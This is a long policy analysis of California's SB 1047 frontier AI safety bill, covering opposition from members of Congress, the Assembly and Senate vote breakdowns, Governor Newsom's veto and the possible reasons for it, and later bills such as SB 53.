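Pelosi issued her own statement the day after the joint letter. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quoted her calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". She wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, and considered SB 1047 "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit". According to The Voice of San Francisco, she said many of her colleagues in Congress shared this view.

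Politico reported a more personal explanation for Pelosi's opposition, that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this on KQED, a San Francisco radio station, saying her position had "nothing to do with elections". Her published reasons were close to those of the eight members, none of whom had a daughter who might run for the seat, so the rivalry is not needed to explain her opposition.

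### Why they disagreed with Democrats in Sacramento

Lofgren and Eshoo anticipated the charge that they were abandoning their own state, and wrote that they had often defended California's laws, including its privacy law, and its Clean Air Act exemptions against federal pre-emption. They considered AI different because only the federal government could negotiate international agreements on it, and because a mistake could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

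Their positions in Congress gave them another reason to prefer federal law. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI, and Eshoo was one of four signatories who sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. A state law would have settled questions that their committees expected to handle. Both said they had relied heavily on the Science Committee's Democratic staff, and they attached the staff's memo on the August amendments to their letter. State legislators had their own staff analyses, which gave much more weight to catastrophic risk.

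Khanna, Lofgren and Eshoo represented parts of Silicon Valley, and Pelosi represented San Francisco, so they had many constituents in the industry. That does not explain why Barragán and Correa opposed the bill, since their districts were in southern Los Angeles County and Orange County.

"Federal Democrats" is also too broad a term for the bill's opponents in Congress. Nine of California's 40 House Democrats publicly opposed the bill in these statements. The other 31 may have agreed, disagreed or had no opinion.

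The case for waiting depended on Congress acting. Wiener told CalMatters that he too would have preferred a federal law and probably would not have proposed SB 1047 had one existed. But he said that, apart from the measure to ban TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, accused members of Congress "mired in gridlock" of obstructing a state that was ready to act.

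After the veto, Lofgren still maintained that Congress and the Biden administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked the members who had opposed SB 1047 to write the parts they had praised into federal law, starting with whistleblower protection (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

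### The Assembly vote

Speaker Rivas voted for SB 1047 nine days after Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to him. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's official *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* reported the vote that evening as 41 to 9. Both figures may have been correct when recorded, because the Assembly lets members add their votes later in the day if this does not change the outcome. If so, the bill had exactly the 41 ayes it needed when the first count closed, and seven more members then joined each side.

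The *Journal* prints names without parties. With party labels added, the vote divides as follows.

| Assembly, 28 August 2024 | Aye | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 15 |

One of the 80 seats was vacant. The Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. The two Republicans who voted yes were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. Both were about to leave the Legislature and had less to fear from their party.

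Two of the nine Democrats who did not vote, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on sick leave. Ortega had supported the bill in committee. The other seven Democrats and all six non-voting Republicans had been counted present that morning and voted on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047, so most of them probably withheld their votes on purpose. Including the seven who voted no, 14 of the 60 Democrats present did not vote for the bill.

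That was a lot compared with other votes that day. The Assembly had already voted on more than 50 bills, and each had received at least 54 ayes and no more than three Democratic noes. SB 1047 also took longer than most bills. CalMatters lists 15 minutes of floor discussion, far less than the bill had received in committee.

### Did technology employers explain the noes?

Evan Low's district included the headquarters of Apple in Cupertino and Nvidia in Santa Clara. Petrie-Norris represented Irvine, which also has many technology companies. The other five Democratic opponents represented places not known for AI: the Bakersfield area (Bains), Sacramento (McCarty), Anaheim (Valencia), Thousand Oaks (Irwin) and the San Fernando Valley (Luz Rivas).

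Most members from San Francisco and Silicon Valley voted for the bill, which suggests that technology employers did not determine the result. The ayes included Matt Haney and Phil Ting of San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, Marc Berman, whose district included Google's home of Mountain View, and Ash Kalra of San Jose. Many of their constituents worked in the industry, but those constituents were divided over the bill, as the letter from AI company employees later showed.

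Connections to the members of Congress fit the no votes a little better. Low's district overlapped with Khanna's, Luz Rivas's with Cárdenas's, and Valencia's with Correa's. Low and Luz Rivas were also running that autumn for the House seats that Eshoo and Cárdenas were giving up. But there are many exceptions. Berman and Kalra shared constituents with Eshoo and Lofgren and voted aye, as did Laura Friedman, who was also running for Congress. With only seven Democratic no votes, several explanations will seem to fit by chance.

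### The second Senate vote

The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 on 29 August, after two minutes of discussion. Josh Becker appears to have been the only Democrat to vote no, and Scott Wilk the only Republican to vote aye. The totals are consistent with this, since Republicans held nine seats after Marie Alvarado-Gil left the Democrats to join them earlier that month. Becker and the eight Republicans other than Wilk would account for the nine noes, and Wilk and 29 Democrats for the 30 ayes, with one Democrat not voting.

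Senate support for the bill fell only slightly between May and August, from 32 ayes to 30, although the noes rose from one to nine. The number of senators not voting fell from seven to one, so most of the new noes probably came from Republicans who had not voted in May. Under California's rules, switching from not voting to a no did not affect the outcome, but these senators now opposed the bill openly.

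Becker's vote is more informative. His district included Menlo Park and Mountain View, where Meta and Google have their headquarters, and he had voted for the bill in the Appropriations Committee in May. Irwin made the same switch in the Assembly, from aye in the privacy committee to no on the floor. By August the bill was considerably easier on developers than the versions they had supported, so the amendments can hardly explain why they turned against it. Perhaps the opponents' arguments persuaded them, or supporting the bill had become politically riskier. They may also have had doubts from the start and voted aye in committee only to keep the bill moving, as legislators often do.

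### A second AI bill from the same session

Becker was not opposed to regulating AI, since he wrote SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers of generative AI to mark the content their systems produce and offer a free tool for detecting it. The Legislature considered SB 942 on almost the same timetable as SB 1047. The vote totals below come from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) and the records already cited.

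| Ayes–noes in 2024 | SB 1047 | SB 942 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Appropriations, 16 May | 5–0 | 5–0 |
| Senate floor, 21 May | 32–1 | 32–1 |
| Assembly privacy committee, 18 June | 8–0 | 8–0 |
| Assembly Judiciary, 2 July | 9–1 | 9–1 |
| Assembly Appropriations, 15 August | 11–3 | 11–0 |
| Assembly floor, 28 August | 48–16 | 73–0 |
| Senate concurrence, 29 August | 30–9 | 34–2 or 35–2 |

LegiScan gives both totals for the last SB 942 vote, one in the bill's history and the other in its table of votes.

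From mid-May to early July, legislators voted in the same numbers for SB 942, a disclosure bill, and SB 1047, which would have created a new duty to prevent catastrophes. In April, SB 942 had drawn one no vote in each of two committees, while SB 1047 had drawn none. The 32 to 1 vote in May was not good evidence of a mandate for frontier AI regulation, because legislators had not yet had to distinguish between the two kinds of law.

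Legislators distinguished sharply between SB 1047 and SB 942 in August. On the Assembly floor, SB 942 received 25 more ayes than SB 1047 did less than an hour later. Of the 16 members who voted against SB 1047, 14 voted for SB 942 and the other two did not vote on it. In the Senate, SB 942 gained two or three ayes between May and August, while SB 1047 lost two.

The comparison is imperfect because the bills differed in many ways and legislators amended both. But it shows that these members, who voted against SB 1047, did not oppose all AI legislation or believe that only Congress should legislate on AI. They objected to something about the bill itself or to the controversy around it.

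### Three ways to read an aye

Supporters took the aye votes as agreement with the policy. In a California Senate press release, Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said that most Californians supported it and "it's great to see lawmakers agree". The best evidence for this reading is that by late August, Democrats who voted for the bill were going against the wishes of Pelosi, eight other members of Congress and most of the industry. They could have avoided the issue by not voting, as seven of their colleagues did. The members who had studied the bill most closely also kept supporting it. Of the eight Democrats on the privacy committee, six voted aye on the floor, Ortega was ill and only Irwin changed sides.

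A more sceptical reading is that Democrats were supporting a fellow Democrat's bill. Legislators vote on hundreds of bills in the last weeks of a session and cannot read them all, so they often rely on the author and the party. This explains the spring votes well, since after four minutes of discussion Democrats gave SB 1047 the same support as an uncontroversial bill.

Deference to Wiener explains the August vote less well. Less than an hour before voting on SB 1047, the Assembly passed another of his bills, on data collection, with the votes of all 60 Democrats present. Earlier that afternoon, 59 of the 60 had voted for SB 227, a bill on unemployment benefits for undocumented workers that split the Assembly almost entirely along party lines. Only 46 voted for SB 1047, so Wiener's name and party were not enough to win over nearly a quarter of the Democrats present. Many of the 46 may still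 have been deferring to him.

The remaining possibility is that legislators expected Newsom to veto the bill and voted aye to please the unions and other supporters, without having to live with the law. The eight members of Congress had asked for a veto two weeks before the floor votes, so every legislator knew that one was possible. But few people can have been sure of it. Even the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed the bill, wrote in its 29 August statement on the bill's passage that it was "unclear whether the governor will sign it" (CCIA 2024).

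Newsom had vetoed a bill similar to SB 227 in 2022, so legislators had good reason to expect him to veto SB 227 too, as he did. Democrats voted for it almost unanimously. If they had been equally confident that he would veto SB 1047, it is hard to see why 14 of those present withheld their votes. Some may have thought that even a symbolic aye would anger the industry, but in that case voting aye carried a political risk despite the expected veto. Expecting a veto may have led individual members to vote aye, but it does not explain the overall result.

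The bill lacked the votes to override a veto under any of these readings. The Senate's 30 ayes were three more than an override needed, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. Even if Cervantes and Ortega had returned and voted aye, Wiener would have needed four more Assembly members. To get them from Democrats who had not voted no, he would have had to win over four of the seven who were at the Capitol that day and had chosen not to vote for the bill.

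## Why the governor vetoed the bill

In his message to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill singled out AI models by their size when the state should regulate them by the risk they pose. Few of the bill's supporters believed this was his real reason, and several blamed donors, party leaders or his hopes of becoming president.

Newsom left out most of the opponents' campaign arguments. He did not mention open-weight models, lawsuits against developers, the cost of compliance or companies leaving the state. He referred to innovation only in general terms, and he did not name any clause that Wiener could have changed to get the bill signed.

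### What Newsom conceded

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote. He also rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. This went against OpenAI's main argument and the demand by some House Democrats to leave AI safety to the federal government.

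These concessions did not commit Newsom to a particular law or date, but they made it harder for him to veto a future frontier safety bill on the ground that only Congress should pass one. They also made this veto harder to explain, because SB 1047's central requirement was a safety protocol. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi found it hard to reconcile Newsom's call for protocols with the view that the bill was bad.

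### Is size the wrong trigger?

Newsom argued that the bill's thresholds, which covered only the largest models, could give the public a "false sense of security" because small, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

In a statement published by the California Senate, Wiener objected that Newsom was accusing the bill of going too far and not far enough. But the two complaints are compatible, because a badly chosen threshold can both miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones.

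Evidence from before and after the veto supports Newsom's point about cheaper models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in March 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first required 10^26 operations would require a tenth as many after a little over two years:

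8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

The estimate was uncertain. Each halving could plausibly take five to 14 months, so the tenfold drop could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that in DeepSeek's own tests performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb used earlier for Llama gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about 3 per cent of the bill's compute threshold, and the reported cost is less than 6 per cent of its cost threshold. The reported cost excludes research and failed experiments, but SB 1047 also counted only the cost of training.

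Later in 2025, Epoch AI published two findings that support the same conclusion. It reported that open models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier on standard tests. It also estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months before. If so, ranking even two successive models from one company by training compute would put the weaker one first.

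The best example of a specialised model comes from biology. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA sequences and released in February 2025, used roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. Later that year, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. This shows that a model at a fiftieth of the bill's threshold can have abilities that matter for biological weapons, though it is not evidence that Evo 2 was dangerous, because its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. To address this problem, Biden's executive order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but SB 1047 had no equivalent.

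Supporters could answer that the threshold was meant to catch the first models to reach a dangerous capability. R1 came after o1, and someone has usually had the chance to test a large model before a small one catches up with it. If SB 1047 had been in force, those tests might have given the state a few months' warning before cheaper models reached the same capability. But a few months is very little time for a legislature to act, and developers of the cheaper models would still have had no duties under the bill.

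The state could not easily have corrected this, because its regulators could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost condition. A model as cheap as V3 would have stayed outside the law whatever compute threshold they set. Newsom's call for "adaptability" is most persuasive on this point.

### Who had asked for the exemption

The cost condition existed because opponents had demanded protection for small developers. Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody wanted to reject SB 1047 for regulating small models too little, since opponents had asked for guarantees that it would apply only to large companies and supporters had gladly agreed.

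That was a slight exaggeration. Lofgren and Eshoo had wanted legislators to help small firms comply instead of exempting them, and Zvi found one commentator, Dean Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's explanation as sincere. Still, most of the people who asked for a veto wanted the bill to cover fewer companies.

The version of the bill that the Senate passed in May was closer to what Newsom said he wanted. It included a capability test for cheaper models and an exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, both of which were meant to account for more than a model's size. The test measured general performance, so it would have missed a specialised model like Evo 2. Legislators removed both provisions in June.

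Newsom was right that the final bill left a gap in its coverage of small models, but a gap is normally a reason to pass a second law. To justify a veto, he also had to show that the bill would create a false sense of security and make Californians less likely to regulate small models later. He offered no evidence for this, and the Legislature had considered dozens of AI bills in that session alone, which suggests it would have kept regulating AI. Zvi Mowshowitz thought a more comprehensive bill would have been more likely to be vetoed.

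### Regulating uses instead of models

Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, quoted by Zvi, gave the examples of small models that help run electrical grids or process medical records, and large models that answer customer service questions.

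A law that regulates how AI is used works well when the users are hospitals, banks or utilities, because the state knows who they are, can inspect them and can require a human to check the system's decisions. A rule for medical AI might address dangerous mistakes by a hospital's small diagnostic model, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

One of Astral Codex Ten's sources suggested a generous reading of Newsom's position, in which a company that adapts GPT-5 for paralegal work takes most of the responsibility for its safety and OpenAI takes little. The blog answered, as it did on open-weight models, that terrorists who adapt a model will not comply with inspections, and SB 1047 was concerned with such people. Newsom promised "severe consequences for bad actors", but punishment comes after the attack and deters only people who expect to be caught and care about it.

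Zvi disputed the claim that the bill put strict standards on basic functions. He wrote that it regulated whether a model was safe to release, not which functions it performed. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill. The model's developer would have had to test it regardless of how the shop used it, because the same model can answer an email and explain how to grow a pathogen. A general-purpose model has no single "deployment" for a regulator to assess when the developer releases it.

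Newsom could have made a better argument for his approach. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the harm in a request often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a charity or a fraudster. Defences that operate where the harm happens, such as spam filters, may therefore work better than any test before release. Opponents had made a simpler version of this argument to the governor in August, when NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

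The argument is persuasive for fraud but much less so for the harms SB 1047 covered. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help making a nerve agent, so a developer can refuse such requests without knowing who is asking. Controls on materials and laboratories would help with biological and chemical weapons, as Lofgren and Eshoo had pointed out, but the state still could not control the attacker's "use" of the model.

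Regulating uses of AI is not necessarily less of a burden on industry either. Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, warned that regulating uses could require ordinary businesses to document everything they did with AI. He cited California's own contractors, who had to record all their uses of generative AI under an order from Newsom. Zvi, who had supported SB 1047, agreed and expected the result to look like European regulation.

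Newsom's veto of another bill that weekend casts some doubt on his interest in regulating high-risk deployments. The bill would have required a human operator in autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds. It regulated a use of AI where mistakes can kill people, whatever the size of the model. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill the year before. Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that he had offered several amendments, which the bill's backers did not accept. He may have objected only to the details, but he was evidently not committed to signing every bill that regulated dangerous uses.

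### The demand for an "empirical trajectory analysis"

Newsom wrote that he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it presumably meant a study of how quickly AI abilities were improving and what risks would likely follow. He asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to produce one, and his office announced their report in June 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

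Newsom had good reason to worry about writing immature science into law. Anthropic had found its own safety policy hard to interpret, and Lofgren and Eshoo had called the available tests underdeveloped. Wiener called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. But Hinton and Bengio could be right about the danger even if nobody yet had a reliable way to measure it.

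However, the bill left the choice of tests largely to developers, and its test records, audits and incident reports would have supplied some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Without such a law, a study of AI's trajectory would have to rely on what companies chose to publish. Newsom also pointed to forthcoming guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, but that guidance depended on a federal government about to change hands. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute, dropping "safety" from its title.

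### What he said before the veto

Newsom discussed the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he feared that SB 1047 would discourage AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don’t want to lose that," he said. He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical".

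In his veto message twelve days later, Newsom again contrasted SB 1047 with bills on "specific, known risks", so his doubts about the evidence were probably not an afterthought. He also vetoed the bill partly because it covered too few models, a complaint that did not appear in his earlier reported remarks. In those, he had worried that the bill would hold the industry back. Zvi thought Newsom had taken a concern about small developers and reversed it.

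Newsom also sounded undecided. He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". He had just watched two leaders in the field argue opposite sides backstage at the conference. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also quotes him as wanting rules that support "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He may have been exaggerating his indecision to avoid offending either side. If he meant it, a fairly small push could have settled the matter, so the veto need not have had any one strong cause.

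In KQED's *California Blinks*, Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested that officials who could not judge the technical arguments may have heard many people in the industry call the bill dangerous and decided that a veto was safer. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the Legislature. In a statement after the veto, he said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). If the size threshold troubled Newsom, his staff could have raised it at any time after June, although governors often stay out of unfinished bills.

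### The narrower bills he signed

On the day of the veto, the governor's office wrote in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days, but it listed 18. The law firm ArentFox Schiff also counted 18 in *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills Into Law*.

| Subject | Bills | What they do |
|---|---|---|
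| Sexual images made with AI | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 | Extend criminal law and make platforms remove images |
| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Require labels on political adverts and restrict deceptive content |
| Performers' likenesses | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Restrict digital replicas of living and dead performers |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Require disclosure to patients and limit insurers' use of AI |
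| Disclosure by developers | AB 2013, SB 942 | Require information on training data and marks on AI content |
| Schools | AB 2876, SB 1288 | Add AI to curriculum planning and set up a working group |
| Government, privacy and definitions | AB 1008, AB 2885, SB 896 | Clarify privacy law, define AI and assess risks to infrastructure |

None of these laws would stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Only the two disclosure laws, AB 2013 and SB 942, put duties mainly on AI developers. Jacqui Irwin, who had voted against SB 1047, wrote AB 2013. Josh Becker, who also appears to have voted against SB 1047, wrote SB 942.

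SB 896 came closest to the subject of SB 1047. It requires the state's emergency services office to study how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. Newsom signed it on the day of the veto. The office was already analysing risks to the energy system with frontier AI companies, and he told it to examine water systems next and then communications. The work might improve the state's defences, but the duty falls on the state, and companies take part voluntarily.

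The list supports the idea that Newsom preferred bills aimed at one specific harm. He also accepted a size threshold in AB 2655, which applies only to platforms with at least a million users in California. A user count measures how many people a false video might reach, so it may be a better proxy for harm than compute is for a model. Even so, he had no general objection to regulating large companies first.

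A narrow scope did not guarantee the governor's signature. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, he vetoed a bill that would have made it easier for people to use their browsers to opt out of the sale of their data, although his own privacy agency had co-sponsored it. The truck bill was also narrow, and technology companies had an interest in stopping both.

### Donors and allies

The most popular explanation among the bill's disappointed supporters was that Newsom vetoed it to please his friends in the technology industry. The founders of Google attended his wedding in 2008, and Marc Benioff, the Salesforce chief executive who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his eldest child. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors gave over $100,000 each to help him survive a recall election in 2021. They included the former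 Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Ron Conway.

In Axios' *Silicon Valley leaders push back on governor recall efforts* (2021), Conway said he "took the lead along with other tech leaders" in rallying opposition to the recall campaign. His part in the veto is much less certain. Astral Codex Ten, which based its account of the SB 1047 campaign on anonymous supporters of the bill, put his donation at $200,000 and wrote that he "apparently" lobbied against the bill. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said he "reportedly" did so. It also reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, whom it called a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist.

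The evidence is even weaker for Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator. Astral Codex Ten named both as influential opponents and guessed that "something vaguely similar" to Conway's relationship with Newsom applied to them. Tan's opposition is clear, because Y Combinator campaigned openly against the bill, but the blog cited no donation, meeting or message connecting either man to Newsom's decision.

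It is also unclear what Conway stood to gain. Transformer reported that he owned stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Astral Codex Ten said it did not fully understand his opposition.

Newsom also defied technology companies at times. In the same month, he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress told the Los Angeles Times that there had been "plenty of issues" on which the industry wished Newsom had acted differently. As a lobbyist, O'Boyle had reason to deny that Newsom was too close to the industry, but SB 976 supports his claim. Companies could still have influenced Newsom's decision on SB 1047, because voters pay less attention to AI than to children's social media.

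### Party leaders and the presidency

Pelosi and eight other House Democrats had publicly opposed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Pelosi thanked Newsom after the veto, and Roll Call (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen did too.

The wording of Newsom's veto message is more useful evidence of whether he deferred to party leaders. After the veto, Lofgren told KQED that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", a phrase very close to Newsom's own. Newsom had adopted the argument Lofgren and Eshoo made in August that the science was immature, but he explicitly rejected their preference for federal law. If he was deferring to party leaders, he did so selectively, and the similarity could equally mean that they had persuaded him.

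Of the explanations for the veto, presidential ambition has the least direct evidence. Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee in September 2024, and KQED noted that Newsom's presidential hopes were presumably on hold, although "some have wondered" whether he wanted to avoid making enemies in the AI industry. On a Hoover Institution podcast, the political commentator Bill Whalen mentioned a New York Times report that Newsom was moving towards the centre in his decisions on that year's bills, but that interpretation concerned hundreds of bills.

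Newsom's ambition could also have led him to sign the bill. Most Californians approved of SB 1047 when pollsters described it, the actors' union and large labour federations supported it, and Transformer noted that voters had said they would blame him personally for a future AI catastrophe. Ambition therefore explains little about the veto unless the explanation also specifies whose support he thought he needed.

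### The state's economy

Newsom's own words and actions are the best evidence for an economic motive. At Dreamforce he warned that signing the wrong bills over a few years "could have a profound impact" on California's competitiveness. He opened the veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In August, the month the Legislature passed SB 1047, he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed an agreement to train students, teachers and workers in AI.

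Newsom also had a fiscal reason to care about the technology industry. O'Boyle described a healthy technology sector as critical to paying for the state's social programmes, and the venture capitalists had made a similar point about tax revenue. OpenAI had warned that the bill could drive businesses away (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). A veto would have seemed the cautious choice to Newsom if he saw even a small chance of losing a very large industry and considered the risks of AI hypothetical.

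The explanation that Newsom vetoed the bill to protect California's AI industry is better documented than the others. It also accounts for the difference between his public remarks and his veto message, since a governor who vetoes a popular safety bill to protect an industry has good reason to emphasise other objections. But this explanation is hard to distinguish from the theory about donors. Investors who wanted a veto would have told Newsom that the bill threatened California's lead in AI, and his public remarks would sound the same whether he believed the investors or only wanted to keep their support.

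### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about how Newsom would treat a later and narrower bill.

| If he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of... | he should sign... | and should reject... |
|---|---|---|
| The flaws named in his message | A bill based on measured risk or on how people use a system | Another bill based on compute and company size |
| Donors and investors | A bill they tolerate | A bill they fight, even if large developers accept it |
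| Party leaders | A bill that California's House Democrats leave alone | A bill they publicly oppose |
| Presidential ambition | A bill that helps him with the voters and donors he needs for 2028 | A bill that costs him their support |
| The state's economy | A cheap bill that large developers can accept, whatever its trigger | A bill that large developers say would drive them away |
| A preference for narrow bills | A disclosure law with no new duty to prevent harm | Another general duty of care, however few companies it covers |

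Newsom signing a modest disclosure law that the industry accepted would be consistent with nearly every explanation in the table, so it would do little to distinguish between them. The details would be more informative. If the law again singled out models by compute, the objection to size cannot have been decisive in 2024. If investors fought the law and Newsom signed it anyway, the donor theory would be much weaker.

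Bills on the uses of AI test the other half of Newsom's message, which accused SB 1047 of overlooking "critical decision-making." In 2024 a bill against discrimination by automated systems failed in the Legislature after nearly 100 companies opposed it, according to KQED. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which covered similar decisions, about jobs, housing and school admissions. In September 2025 she postponed the bill to the following year, which according to LAist left time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns had helped to stop it. Newsom did not have to decide on AB 1018 that year, but Bauer-Kahan apparently was not sure he would sign it.

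## Which later frontier AI bills became law

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same author. New York enacted a similar law that December. In 2026 Illinois required yearly audits of the largest frontier developers, and California passed two laws on the people who carry out such audits. These later bills can be seen as further tests of political receptivity to frontier AI regulation, with different provisions from SB 1047, although the technology and the politics were changing too.

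### Advice and warnings after the veto

The day after the veto, Dean Ball called it wise in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He thought the bill had tried to do too much at once. Only its liability rules had received serious public debate, while the identity checks on data-centre customers, a major policy in their own right, had barely come up. Ball advised supporters to split the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and expected serious work on any of them to produce something sensible.

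In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Kohler and Klaus (2024) wanted to keep more of the bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies could develop their own safety methods but the law would set a minimum standard of transparency and care. Because developers already owed reasonable care under negligence law, Kohler and Klaus thought future debates should focus less on whether to impose liability and more on what careful development involves. They thought independent audits could help answer that question and had received too little attention during the campaign. They attributed part of the controversy to perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language in early versions of the bill.

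John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, welcomed the veto in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (Bailey, 2024). He recommended more research, greater transparency and more effort to build consensus. He also told the industry to start educating lawmakers instead of lobbying against bills once they appeared. Bailey thought talk of catastrophe was already giving way to a more measured debate, and cited that autumn's discussions at the United Nations as evidence.

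Some supporters of SB 1047 warned the industry that it would regret the bill's defeat. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* summarised their argument that people hostile to technology would write the next bill, whereas moderates friendly to Silicon Valley had written this one. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host concerned about AI risk, asked whether supporters should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one large bill. Zvi, who was more pessimistic, thought that if lawmakers could not regulate models or computing power, the only options were European-style regulation or almost none.

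Jack Clark of Anthropic expected an outcome between those extremes. IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes* quoted him calling SB 1047 "a promising first step" and pledging that Anthropic would seek consensus the following year.

### The governor's working group

Fei-Fei Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Chayes led Newsom's working group. Li had been the best-known academic critic of SB 1047, so opponents could not easily dismiss the group as a front for the bill's supporters. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

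Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made transparency central to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and lawmakers need that information to write sensible rules. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists what the group wanted disclosed, including risks, cybersecurity, tests before release, effects after release and the sources of training data.

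The group also favoured outside risk assessment and a system for reporting harmful incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It suggested protecting employees who disclose dangerous conduct even if the conduct is legal, as it might be when a company releases a model in breach of its own safety policy.

Bommasani and colleagues did not recommend a single threshold for deciding whom to regulate, because they considered any one threshold inadequate. They wanted lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. They also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build an influential and potentially risky model, while a revenue test might catch a large firm in another industry that was only trying out AI.

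### How SB 53 changed before it passed

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, it covered whistleblower protection and CalCompute, two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, three weeks before the working group reported. Wiener added the rules on safety plans and incident reports in July, so the unanimous vote is little evidence that senators supported them.

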